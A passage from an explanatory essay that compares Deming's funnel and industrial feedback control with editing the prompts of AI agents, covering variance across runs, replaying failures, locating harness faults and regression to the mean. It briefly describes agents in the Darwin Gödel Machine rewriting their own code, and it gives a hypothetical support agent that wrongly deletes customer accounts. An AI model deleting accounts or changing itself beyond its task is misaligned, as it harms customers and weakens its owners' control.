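With the earlier drift of r = 0.01 and limits at half of σ, the operator adjusts about once in 30 results instead of after every one, and the variance rises from 1.105σ² to about 1.15σ². Such a chart looks like a control chart, but its limits are set to balance costs. Box notes that they are typically much narrower than the limits people use to detect special causes.

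Del Castillo and Göb also describe later work on the policy. The best limits widen near the end of a production run, because too few parts remain for an adjustment to recover its cost. Other researchers found that if an operator can't set the machine exactly, so that each adjustment adds an error of its own, a policy much like a dead band is best even when adjusting is free. Similarly, if a machine doesn't drift but may have started off target, a fixed adjustment cost means that a small set-up error isn't worth correcting. Del Castillo and Göb see the same form outside manufacturing, in insulin treatment, where the dose depends on measured glucose, and in transfers of cash between branches of a company.

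### Catalyst and viscosity at General Electric

Vander Wiel and colleagues tried feedback on a General Electric process that made a polymer resin in five reactors, one batch at a time. The target viscosity was 100 in coded units, and staff could influence viscosity by changing the amount of catalyst, normally 50 coded gallons. Viscosity drifted because some material always stayed behind in the reactor between batches, the plant reused its solvents, and all five reactors used the same raw materials.

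Experienced operators originally set the catalyst by judgement. Later the plant used a control chart, and staff changed the catalyst by one gallon whenever the chart signalled. That step was loosely based on a rule of thumb that a gallon raises viscosity by 0.75 units. The researchers fitted a model to about 450 batches from May and June 1988, checked it against later data, and settled on 1.5 units per gallon. Someone who used the rule of thumb to correct a whole miss would therefore have made a correction twice as large as needed. This is a gain of 2, at which even a stable process goes out of control.

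Their own formula set how far the next batch's catalyst should be from 50 gallons. It took 80% of the last batch's difference from 50, then subtracted 0.4 gallons for every unit by which the last viscosity was too high. If a batch with 50 gallons came out at 105, which is 5 units too high, the next one got 48 gallons, which should lower the viscosity by 3 units. If that batch was on target, the one after got 48.4. The catalyst drifts back towards 50 because disturbances in this model fade with time, whereas the funnel's slips are permanent. When the laboratory was late with a measurement, the formula used a forecast from the previous batch.

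The researchers compared the size of a typical miss, the square root of the average squared deviation from 100, on one reactor:

| Data | No adjustment (calculated) | What happened | Formula, no laboratory delays (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, 106 batches | 6.00 | 4.15, operators in charge | 2.96 |
| 1989, 213 batches | 8.62 | 3.48, formula in charge | 3.37 |

The operators in 1988 were not tampering, because their adjustments cut the typical miss by about 30% compared with using a fixed amount of catalyst. The formula was expected to cut it by nearly 30% more, and even if every measurement had been late, the typical miss with the formula would have been 3.66. These calculated figures depend on the estimate of 1.5 units per gallon, but the plant's actual typical miss fell from 4.15 to 3.48, even though the underlying process had become more variable.

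To deal with causes that the formula might hide, the researchers added a cumulative sum chart, which adds up deviations from target over many batches and signals when the total passes a limit. They also chose to leave about a quarter of any sudden, permanent shift uncorrected so that the chart could detect it. Most engineers would have removed that remainder, but the researchers wanted to find out what had caused the shift.

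The staff used the chart to find a faulty feed valve that left catalyst in the line and caused spikes in viscosity when certain reactors went on or off line. The chart's signals also came mostly when something had gone wrong with the temperature. An engineering study confirmed that the reactors sometimes couldn't transfer heat fast enough. The plant reprogrammed its temperature control, which significantly reduced the variation further, and began rebuilding the heat-exchange system.

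Vander Wiel and colleagues report that the standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35% and that the share of product outside specification fell to nearly zero. They don't separate the formula's effect from that of the repairs, and other engineering projects were under way at the same time, so the 35% can't be credited to adjusting alone. The case is better evidence against the bandaid complaint. A plant can compensate for a disturbance and still find its cause if someone watches for signs that the compensation is no longer working as expected and then investigates.

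### What to find out before adjusting

*Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) shows with simple examples that the best scheme depends on the kind of disturbance, how the process responds to an adjustment, and the costs. The funnel's operator first needs to know whether the average drifts and, if so, how fast.

Leaving the settings alone for a while will show whether the process drifts. In the drift model with no adjustments, the squared difference between two results k drops apart averages σ²(2 + kr). On a stable process it averages 2σ² at any distance. With r = 0.01 it is 2.01σ² for neighbours and 3σ² for results 100 drops apart, so slow drift shows up only in a long record. If people have been adjusting all along, they can use a log of their changes to subtract the effects afterwards, as the General Electric researchers did with the catalyst,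 but only if they know what each change does to the result. Vander Wiel and colleagues say feedback should be used only if past data predict future results and the adjustment has a predictable effect.

Small corrections after every result are fine when adjusting takes almost no operator time, causes almost no stoppage and introduces almost no error. If the time, stoppage and errors are substantial in total, a dead band is better, which means the operator adjusts only when the deviation from the target exceeds a set limit.

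An operator who can't find out whether the process drifts can limit the possible loss by using a small gain. A gain of 0.1 adds about 5% to the variance of a stable process and is almost ideal at r = 0.01, whereas full correction at least doubles the variance in both cases. This requires that the operator be able to make a tenth of the full correction.

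## How changing a prompt differs from moving the funnel

A funnel operator who is unsure whether to adjust can make a tenth of the correction. The owner of an AI agent usually can't add a tenth of an instruction. For example, the prompt either tells the agent to count the 30 days from delivery or it doesn't. Patching a prompt differs from moving a funnel in several other ways too, but people tamper with both for much the same reasons.

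### What the two have in common

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's results vary when nobody changes anything. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, they ran six coding agents ten times each, at two settings, on 500 real software issues. With everything held fixed, an agent's best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the random choice of words, did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then reached different solutions.

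Results on a single task vary far more than these averages. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the issues in a typical run, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar split for one coding agent on 32 test cases. Over five runs, 15 cases passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 had mixed results. A failure on one of those 16 may be chance, whereas the case that always failed points to a built-in fault.

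A single failure can also tempt a developer to change the prompt. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers who write standing instructions for coding agents. About 78% said they change these instructions mainly to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a prohibition. The survey may overstate how much editing is a reaction to failures, because in the 83 project histories the researchers examined, the most common reason for a change was to add context.

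The correction also stays in place after the run that prompted it. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged 118 agent failures, most of them over six weeks in one personal repository, and later replayed the tasks from five of them with and without each fix. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur in any run, even without the fix. Three runs per condition are too few to show that a failure has gone, and the replays used different models from the original incidents. But the fixes were still there, and nothing had signalled that anyone should check whether the agent needed them.

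### A failure has no distance or direction

The funnel's operator knows that the marble stopped 3 cm to the right, but the shop owner knows only that the agent wrongly refused a refund, not how close it came to granting one. He also can't tell how much a particular wording will change the agent's behavior, or even in which direction.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) gives an extreme example from a small pilot with agents that had no assigned goal. Under the original prompt, an agent running on a Qwen model stated in 60% of runs that it needed an instruction. Two rewordings with the same meaning changed this rate to 0% and 100%. With only ten runs per wording, many smaller differences in the pilot could be chance, but the gap between 0% and 100% could not.

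Some automatic tools treat written feedback on a failure as if it showed which way to change the prompt. Their designers call the feedback a "textual gradient", after the calculation that shows a learning program which way to change each of its numbers. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this by giving such a tool deliberately wrong answers. If the feedback worked like a gradient, the wrong answers should have made the prompts much worse. On three sets of science, logic and arithmetic questions, the researchers found no significant drop in performance, although they could have missed a modest one. The tool often improved the prompts anyway. The researchers attribute this to the tool mostly adding general advice, such as to reason step by step, which helps whatever the failure was.

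In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), Rong He ran a more direct test using public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code. For each edit, the system had picked one of the agent's failures at random and based the edit on it. If the edits were aimed at those failures, they should have repaired them more often than the agent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure they were based on, compared with about 16 expected if the edits were no more likely to repair that failure than any other.

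But in that system, the model that wrote the edit saw only a general proposal, not the failure. In a separate experiment, a small model rewrote its own instructions after seeing a failed question and the correct answer. It then got that question right 20 points more often than when it had seen a similar failure instead. For a second small model, the difference was 7 points, which could be due to chance. So a failure can help someone decide what to change in a prompt, especially if they know the right answer, but it doesn't measure how large the change should be.

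### Pass or fail instead of centimetres

An agent's result is often just a pass or a fail, and rule 2's doubling of the variance has no direct counterpart there. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the probability of success. The average result is p. A success lies 1 − p above the average and a failure lies p below it, so

variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

When each run either succeeds or fails, the success rate determines the variance, which is 0.09 at 90% and peaks at 0.25 at 50%. Rule 2 doubles the variance without changing the average, but a prompt edit can't do that. Variance is also a poor measure of harm here, because an agent that falls from 50% to 10% success is much worse, yet its variance drops from 0.25 to 0.09.

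Suppose an owner changes the prompt constantly, and the versions' success rates average 90%. A customer who gets one of these versions at random has a 90% chance of success, so the variance of a single result is 0.09, the same as with a fixed prompt that succeeds 90% of the time. Careless editing can still do harm by lowering the average, or by making the success rate vary between versions, so that customers who get a bad version all receive worse service at the same time.

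### A toy model of untested edits

A toy model, with numbers not taken from any real agent, shows how such movement adds up. In the model, each untested edit shifts the success rate by an independent random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The variances add, so after m edits the success rate has a standard deviation of √m percentage points.

After 25 edits, that is 5 points. An owner who started at 90% and never measured again would have about a one-in-six chance of running an agent that succeeds less than 85% of the time.

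Now suppose the owner counts successes in batches of n runs. If τ is the standard deviation of the success rate between versions, and the average success rate is p, then

variance of a batch's success rate = p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n)τ²

The first term is the ordinary variation between runs, and the second comes from the edits. For batches of 100 runs at an average of 90%:

| Untested edits | Standard deviation of the true success rate | Standard deviation of a batch's success rate | Batch variance compared with no edits |
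|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 3.0 points | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 2 points | 3.6 points | 1.4 times |
| 9 | 3 points | 4.2 points | 2.0 times |
| 25 | 5 points | 5.8 points | 3.75 times |

On these assumptions, it takes nine edits to double the variance, whereas rule 2 doubles the marble's variance with a single move of the funnel. Under rule 2 the variance then stops growing, but with prompt edits it continues to grow. The growth is hard to see when batches are small. With ten runs per batch, 25 edits raise the standard deviation only from 9.5 to 10.6 points, which an owner who reads ten conversations a week would hardly notice.

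The model's most important assumption is that the average effect of an edit is zero. If edits instead lose a fifth of a point each on average, 25 of them lose 5 points, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of edits rather than its square root. If they gain a fifth of a point each on average, patching improves the agent at the same rate. The model also leaves out the ceiling at 100%, which an agent starting at 90% could soon reach.

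One run in the Darwin Gödel Machine logs resembles the toy model, because each working edit replaced the previous version whether or not the score had risen. The agent started at 20%, and its highest score in 80 attempts was 23.3%. Rong He could compare 25 of those edits with the version before. In the toy model, 25 edits with a step of 1 point would on average take the success rate to a peak a little over 3 points above the start, which fits this run. Smaller steps plus scoring noise would fit too. Edits had larger effects in the system's main run, where Rong He estimates their standard deviation at about 6.4 points after allowing for noise. But those edits changed the agent's code, and a one-line prompt patch may have a much smaller effect.

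### How far small changes of wording move results

Edits that don't change a prompt's meaning give a lower limit on how much editing can affect the score. Rong He changed only the spaces and line breaks in part of the instructions for two small models, ten times each. The score changed by −0.4 to +1.7 points for one model and by −1.7 to +4.2 points for the other.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's success rate on a single question. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, a set of hard science questions, asking each one 100 times per wording. Changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" moved the success rate on some questions by up to 60 points, in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole set. An agent owner who edits the prompt and retries only the failed task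 could therefore see a large improvement when the average has not moved.

Even when a prompt gives steady results, a small change in its wording can produce very different ones. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose the top 20 genes from a fixed dataset. For some models, two similar prompts gave lists with very little overlap, even though each prompt gave nearly the same list every time.

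Wording seems to matter more when the agent has more possible actions to choose from. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), most leading models lost little accuracy when testers rephrased the instructions in τ-bench, a test in which only a narrow set of tool calls is valid. On GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead the agent to a different web search, several models' accuracy fell markedly. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found almost no effect from rotating paraphrases of the requests, with success at 0.30 against 0.33 in one set-up and 0.98 against 0.97 in another. The shop owner's refund agent has only three tools, which makes it closer to τ-bench than to GAIA, so an unlucky phrase would probably do less harm there than in a research agent.

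*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of standing instructions. In it, the coding agent Claude Code was given different instruction files on 58 bug-fixing tasks that it solved only some of the time. Its pass rate was 63.8% with either expert-written instructions or files drawn at random from the internet, and 50.0% with no instruction file. When the file held just one randomly drawn instruction, the pass rate differed by up to 17 percentage points depending on the instruction.

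Each figure comes from 58 uncertain tasks, so chance alone would typically separate the best and worst of three such figures by about 11 points. The agent with no instruction file scored 50.0% in one experiment and 60.3% in another. Although the measured effect looks large for one line, the results fit a wide range of true effects, including effects as small as the toy model's.

### Corrections that push one way

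Under rule 2, the operator corrects misses on both sides of the target. An agent's owner edits the prompt only after failures that someone reports. The shop's customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but nobody complains about getting one that the policy doesn't allow.

Suppose the funnel's operator sees only the marbles that stop to the right of the target, and applies rule 2 to those. When a marble rolls a distance e to the right and stops past the target, the operator moves the funnel to a distance e to the left of the target. The funnel never moves back, because the operator doesn't see misses to the left. It therefore stands as far left of the target as the longest rightward roll so far. If the rolls follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that distance is about 2.5σ on average after 100 drops.

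By then only about one marble in 100 still stops to the right. The operator sees almost no misses and reasonably concludes that the corrections worked, while nearly all the marbles are landing well to the left. In the same way, a shop owner who makes the prompt more lenient after every complaint could end up with very few complaints and a large bill for refunds. The owner could discover this by checking a random sample of all refund decisions, but not by reading only the complaints.

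Since developers typically respond to errors with prohibitions, their instructions may also favour caution. It is unclear whether this harms results. Zhang and colleagues removed 18 expert-written instructions one at a time. Only three removals clearly lowered the score, and all three were of prohibitions. The largest drop, 20 points, came from removing "do not refactor unrelated code", though with 18 comparisons even that could be chance. However, the software developer Simon Willison has passed on advice from Anthropic that lists of "don't do X" can make the latest models' results worse.

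### Lasting instructions and unrelated tasks

A funnel has one position, so each move replaces the last, whereas patches accumulate in a prompt. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that instruction files more than triple in length over their lifetimes. Length by itself may do little harm. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told a coding agent to put a marker comment in every function it wrote. Over 1,650 sessions, compliance did not detectably depend on whether the file had 25 lines or 500, or on whether a second file contradicted the instruction. But a marker comment is very easy to add, so length or contradictions might reduce compliance more when instructions are harder.

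The funnel also has a single target, whereas an agent uses one prompt for every task. An edit that fixes one task can therefore break another that passed before. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run on real software issues, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from a commercial product. In April 2026 the company added an instruction to Claude Code's standing prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After release, broader testing showed that this limit on message length had reduced the quality of the code, with scores falling by 3% on one of the tests. The company removed the instruction four days after adding it.

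Revising a prompt after a failure can break far more answers than it fixes. In one of Rong He's experiments, a small model revised a sound three-line prompt after seeing one of its failures. On average, the new version fixed about 10 failures, broke about 44 correct answers and lowered the score by 19 points. More than half of the newly wrong answers had errors of form, such as running too long, because the model had often rewritten the line that controlled length and format. More lenient scoring roughly halved the loss. In a second study, where the model couldn't edit that line, the average loss was at most 1 point, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

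### Edits that make the agent better

Once the funnel is over the target, moving it can only make the results worse, but editing a prompt can still help. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be stable and still have a missing or wrong instruction. Fixing that instruction changes the process itself, like laying a thicker cloth under the marble.

Rong He planted such a fault by telling a small model to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, which cut its arithmetic accuracy from 90% to 10%. A program then edited the instructions after failures over eight rounds, keeping an edit only if the score on a separate set of questions did not fall. This removed the rounding instruction and raised accuracy on new questions by 13 to 15 points. The same procedure gained less than 1 point when it started from sound instructions.

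Faults that nobody planted can also be repaired. In another experiment, an agent answered questions about a shop's orders by writing short programs, and it regularly compared amounts in dollars with amounts in cents. Edits to the instructions or code raised accuracy by 9.8 points, but Rong He had restricted each edit to the part that needed changing, which the owner of a real agent would first have to find.

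Cai and colleagues examined 160 changes to instructions in ordinary software projects and found that the share of the projects' files complying with the instructions rose from 49% to 72% after the change. They had no comparison group, and a file can comply with an instruction without being any better. Still, the rise is evidence against the idea that all such editing is noise.

### Which rule each patching habit resembles

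Alternating between "be brief" and "be thorough" is the patching habit closest to moving the funnel, because an error in length has a distance and a direction. Suppose the prompt sets a target of 100 words, and the agent's answers average 100 words with a standard deviation of 20. After a 130-word answer, the owner lowers the target by 30, to 70. If the next answer has 60 words, the owner raises the target by 40, to 110. This is rule 2, and if the agent follows each new target, the standard deviation rises to about 28 words.

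The habit becomes rule 3 if the owner goes back to the original prompt each time and overcompensates for the last answer. The owner responds to a long answer with "be brief", to the curt reply that follows with "be very thorough", and to the essay after that with "never write more than one sentence". Each instruction is stronger than the last because the owner is reacting to an answer that the previous instruction caused.

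Repeatedly rewording a patch is like rule 4. The owner rewords the patch to fix a side effect, then rewords the new version, each time starting from the current text rather than from what the shop wants. The wording can drift a long way, like the training in Deming's example of workers who each train their own replacement. An owner who checks every new wording against the shop's written returns policy has a fixed target again.

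## Deciding whether one failure calls for a change

The refused kettle refund could have been ordinary variation, the result of a broken order system, or the result of a gap in the prompt. Only a gap in the prompt is a good reason to add an instruction. An owner who has just seen an agent fail can usually tell these apart in six steps:

1. Contain the harm.
2. Replay the task, which means running it again several times with nothing changed.
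3. Compare the failure with the base failure rate, the share of runs that fail while nobody is changing the agent.
4. Check what changed recently.
5. Find out which part of the harness is responsible. The harness is everything around the model that shapes its work, including the prompt, tools, memory and automatic checks.
6. Leave the agent alone, log the failure, or change something.

### Containing the harm and replaying the task

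The shop owner limits the harm by paying the refund and checking whether the agent has turned away other customers for the same reason. If the agent could do more damage, he can switch off the tool involved or send such requests to staff for a few days. He should also save the conversation, everything the tools returned, and the prompt and model versions.

He needs those records for the replay. Suppose the order system returned no delivery date on Monday but is working again on Tuesday. A replay on Tuesday would go well, and the owner would wrongly conclude that the refusal happened by chance. If he gives the agent Monday's tool results instead, it will probably refuse again. The replay should run on a test copy of the shop's systems, because five replays could otherwise issue five real refunds.

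*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often failures recur. The researchers collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks and reran each task three times. A plain rerun reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, and 41% of the failures recurred in all three reruns. Replaying the recorded model and tool outputs up to the fault raised these figures to 81% and 52%.

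Most of the reruns that avoided the original failure still didn't succeed. Rerunning led to success on at most 6.9% of the tasks within three attempts, even when the system got feedback on its earlier answer. The owner should therefore note how each rerun fails, since a task that fails differently each time gives little support to any particular fix.

### What a second failure shows

Suppose an agent handles 100 tasks equally often. Of these, 95 are sound and fail 5% of the time by chance. The other five are faulty and always fail. In 10,000 runs each task comes up 100 times, so the sound tasks produce 475 failures and the faulty ones produce 500. After one failure, the chance that the task is faulty is 500/975, or 51%.

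If we replay every failed run once, all 500 failures on faulty tasks happen again, but only about 24 of the 475 on sound tasks do. So if a replay also fails, the chance that the task is faulty is 500/524, or about 95%. If the replay succeeds, the task can't be one of the five that always fail.

When marbles are dropped through a fixed funnel, one miss doesn't help predict the next. But an agent's failures often come from both noise and persistent defects, which keep causing failures until somebody removes them.

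The overall failure rate doesn't show the mixture, because each task has its own probability of success, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. The agent in the example fails 9.75% of its runs. It would have the same overall rate if all 100 tasks failed 9.75% of the time, but then a replay after a failure would fail about 10% of the time instead of 54%.

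The number of replays an owner needs depends on how often sound tasks fail. Each further failure multiplies the odds that the task is faulty by 20 if sound tasks fail 5% of the time, but only by 3.3 if they fail 30% of the time. With five faulty tasks in 100, the chance that the task is faulty is:

| Failures in a row | Sound tasks fail 5% | Sound tasks fail 10% | Sound tasks fail 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
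| 1 | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| 2 | 95% | 84% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98% | 66% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 87% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% |

A successful replay is less conclusive if defects don't cause a failure every time. If the five faulty tasks each fail 80% of the time, a task that fails once and then succeeds still has a 15% chance of being faulty. A second success lowers that chance to below 4%.

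Some real agents show a similar mixture. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software issues. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28. It failed about 32% of all runs, so these 28 account for roughly 58% of the failures. Some of those issues may be solvable, because an agent that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row.

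The proportions differ a lot between agents and tasks, so an owner should estimate them from the agent's own runs. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests models on aircraft emergency procedures, 31% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures in three runs. In *ContractBench* (2026), only 13% gave varying results, mostly on a few tasks that depend on timing.

### The base failure rate and recent changes

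An agent that handles 50 tasks a week and fails 5% of them will fail at least once in 92% of weeks. It will fail three or more times in nearly half of weeks, so three failures in a week are no reason to think anything has changed. Eight or more would happen by chance in only about one week in 300. Control limits are one way to flag such a week automatically.

To make this comparison, the owner needs a count of all similar requests, including those that went well. If nobody has kept a count, the owner can roughly estimate the failure rate by rerunning 100 old requests. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate will typically be off by about two percentage points.

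A task that passed last week can fail this week even if the agent's set-up hasn't changed. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web interfaces, one agent scored 52.5% in each of two runs with the same set-up, but 17% of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other.

The owner should still list what has changed since the task last worked. The supplier may have replaced the model, a programmer may have changed a tool, or somebody may have edited the prompt or a document the agent reads. If the old version is still available, the owner can run the failed task five times on each version. Suppose all five runs fail on the new version and none fail on the old one. If the change had made no difference, five failures in ten runs would all occur on the new version only one time in 252. If the old version is gone, the owner can compare failure rates in the log before and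 after the change.

### How people react to noisy results

Owners who rely on impressions instead of these comparisons are likely to misjudge failures in a predictable way. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) had 50 University of Chicago students predict the colour of the next ball in a series. The draws started from an urn of mostly red balls, but before each one there was a small chance of a permanent switch to an urn of mostly blue balls. The students knew the contents of both urns and the chance of a switch, and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction.

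The students changed their predictions 42% more often than an ideal predictor would have. The best strategy is to predict blue as soon as the chance that a switch has happened exceeds 50%. When the urns were hard to tell apart (60% against 40% red) and switches were rare, students on average first predicted blue when that chance was only 11%. When the urns were very different (90% against 10% red) and the chance of a switch was 20% per draw, they waited until it was 90%. Some of the excess over 50% was unavoidable, because a single blue ball in that condition already raises the chance to about 75%.

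Massey and Wu explain this by saying that people respond mainly to the results they see and too little to the process that produces them. But when 40 students in another of the experiments estimated probabilities instead of predicting colours, they underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. Again, they underreacted mainly when the evidence was clear and changes were common.

A stable agent that occasionally fails by chance resembles the urns that are hard to tell apart, so its owner is likely to see a change where there is none. If several reliable tasks start failing just after the supplier replaces the model, the case is closer to the very different urns, and the owner may react too slowly. An owner who has just learned about tampering might be especially inclined to dismiss those failures as noise. If the new model raises the failure rate from 5% to 15%, an owner who handles 50 tasks a week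 and waits four weeks will have about 20 extra failures.

Practice doesn't help much. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), 240 students each played 20 rounds with the same pair of urns and the same chance of a switch. After each round, they learned whether and when a switch had happened. Their pattern of over- and underreaction weakened only modestly. Agent owners seldom get such clear feedback.

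More frequent reports can make overreaction worse. Lurie and Swaminathan's *Is timely information always better?* (2009) reports this from four experiments on managing stock under random demand. In the first, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, 76 students ordered a perishable product for an imaginary shop. Some ordered and received reports every day, others once or twice a week. All of them eventually saw the same daily sales figures, but the daily group earned less, particularly when demand varied a lot. They tended to give too much weight to the previous day's sales.

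The daily group could have matched the weekly group's results by placing the same order every day. An agent owner could similarly review ordinary failures once a week and keep immediate alerts for dangerous ones.

### Finding the part responsible

The same visible failure can have different causes. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied small agents that sometimes needed to ask the user a question. Across three models, in 45–67% of test episodes the agent asked a reasonable question, got an answer, and then asked again instead of acting. The harness wasn't showing the agent its own earlier question. When the researchers included that question in the text the model read, the repeated asking fell to zero on both models tested with this change. An owner who didn't know about the missing question would be tempted to add an instruction such as "do not ask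 for information you already have".

They later retrained one of these models to ask fewer unnecessary questions. In 9 to 15 of every 100 episodes, the retrained model asked again for answers it already had, even though it could now see its earlier question. So adding the earlier question would have fixed only the first failure, which the harness caused, and not the second, which came from the model's training.

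The study also tested an instruction not to ask needless questions, such as which draft to send when only one fits the request. An automatic supervisor watched some episodes and intervened when the agent asked such a question. Over three sets of 200 episodes, adding the instruction raised interventions from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66, and from 72 to 82. The model was small and the task artificial, so a large commercial agent might respond differently.

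Reading the transcript of a failed run often doesn't reveal the cause. Shen and colleagues restarted their coding agent many times from successive points in 47 failed runs to find the step where its chance of success fell most. They also asked four AI judges to mark the first mistake in each run. Only seven of the 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. At about two thirds of the steps the judges marked, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. The researchers also checked ten steps marked by a human reader and found no fall at five of them.

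The two newest judges also found mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs. So before writing an instruction against an apparent mistake, the owner should look for it in successful runs. If the mistake is just as common in those runs, it probably didn't cause the failure.

Sometimes the agent's work is fine and the check is wrong. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had passed honestly. The reference solution was broken in 14 of them, and eight ran into limits of the test infrastructure. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), the pass rate on one programming task rose from 5% to 80% after repairs to the benchmark. A task that fails on every replay has a persistent fault somewhere, but the fault may not be in the prompt.

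The most direct way to find the responsible part is to change one part at a time and rerun the task. In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns from such experiments. Their test agent, which handled support for a simulated telephone company, had five replaceable parts: an instruction, the general prompt template, a policy document, a support procedure, and a setting for calling several tools at once. Each part had one prepared replacement. They tried the replacements in different combinations over 5,280 runs, then trained a model to predict from a new run which replacement would help. It could also recommend no change or leave the case unresolved.

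On 83 new failures, DAAF picked a replacement that worked in 81% of cases. A language model that read the transcript and a description of each part managed 41%, barely better than the 37% expected from picking at random. The researchers then made the chosen changes and ran the tasks again, including 31 that had succeeded before:

| Method | Failed tasks that now succeeded | Successful tasks that now failed |
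|---|---|---|
| Rerun with no change | 12% | about 27% |
| Part chosen by a language model | 36% | 19% |
| Part chosen by DAAF | 63% | 3% |

The 27% follows from the paper's overall success rate. An owner who made a useless edit and reran only the failures would have seen about one in eight of them succeed.

Much of DAAF's advantage may come from one part, the support procedure. Replacing only that part changed the outcome in 52% of the training comparisons, while replacing any one of the other four parts changed it in about 1%. The system may largely have learned that the support procedure was weak, which an owner could discover by trying each replacement on a few failed tasks.

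Testing one part at a time can miss a fault that matters only after another fault is fixed. When the researchers had already replaced other parts, replacing one of the four that had seemed unimportant changed the outcome in 21–31% of comparisons. Some of these changes may be noise, because results vary more when the agent succeeds about half the time.

### Rare failures that do serious damage

How often a failure happens matters less when a single one is very expensive. Suppose a support agent handles 1,000 requests a month. In 5% of them it asks a needless question that costs $2 of staff time, which adds up to $100 a month. In one request in 10,000 it deletes a customer's account, which costs $20,000 to put right, or an average of $2,000 a month.

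| Failure | Expected number per month | Cost of each | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless question | 50 | $2 | $100 |
| Deleted account | 0.1 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The deletion is 500 times rarer, but its expected loss is 20 times larger. Replays are of little use here because twenty of them would have only a 0.2% chance of showing the deletion again. It would take about 30,000 runs without a deletion to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000.

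The owner doesn't need to know the rate that precisely. Suppose customers legitimately ask for 40 account deletions a month, and staff approval costs $1 each. If approval reliably stops wrong deletions, it is worth the $40 a month as long as wrong deletions would otherwise happen more than twice in a million requests. Seeing one wrong deletion in a few thousand requests gives the owner ample reason to act immediately.

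Counting failures without weighing how serious they are can make a harmful change look good. Zavattari and colleagues greatly reduced an agent's needless questions by adjusting its model's internal signals while it ran. But the agent also acted on unclear requests slightly more often (in one set of tests, 11 times in about 100, up from 8). Their main score counts both errors equally, although they acknowledge that acting on an unclear request is more serious.

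### Leaving it, logging it or changing something

The owner can leave the agent alone if the replays succeed, the failure rate is normal, and the harm is small. If the agent still fails too often for the shop's needs, the way to improve it is to study many failures together, as the shoemaker did with the broken thread.

When the evidence is unclear, the owner can log the failure and wait. A useful entry records the request, what the tools returned, the versions in use, the replay results and the suspected cause. If a similar request fails later, the owner can count the two failures together.

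A change makes sense when the task keeps failing and the owner has found the part responsible, or when the possible damage is too great to wait. Occasionally the owner can skip most of the replays because the fault is obvious. For example, if the return period is 60 days in the prompt but 30 in the shop's policy, the owner can correct the prompt without statistical evidence.

In the kettle case, the owner has to remove his new instruction before replaying the request, so that he tests the same agent that refused the refund. He can then run the request five times with the tool results from that morning. If those results lack a delivery date, he should repair the order system and decide what the agent should do when a date is missing. If the agent has the date and grants the refund all five times, the refusal was probably due to chance, and he can log it and leave the instruction out. If it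 has the date but refuses all five times, the likely cause is that the prompt doesn't specify how to count the 30 days. He can then put the instruction back and test it on other refund requests before deciding whether to keep it.

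## Testing a prompt patch before keeping it

The next refund request would probably have gone through without the shop owner's new instruction, though he took its success as a sign that the instruction worked. If an agent gets a task right 90% of the time, a single rerun after an edit that has no effect still has a 90% chance of passing.

### Why useless patches seem to work

When someone picks out a result because it was unusually bad, the next result is usually more ordinary. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Owners patch prompts after failures and rarely after successes, so the "before" in their comparison is nearly always a bad result.

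Testing more tasks doesn't help if the owner picks only those that just failed. Suppose the shop has 100 test requests, and the agent handles each one correctly 90% of the time. Running each request once gives about ten failures. The owner adds an instruction that has no effect and reruns those ten, and about nine of them pass. If he had also rerun the 90 that passed the first time, about nine of those would have failed, and the total number of passes would have stayed at about 90.

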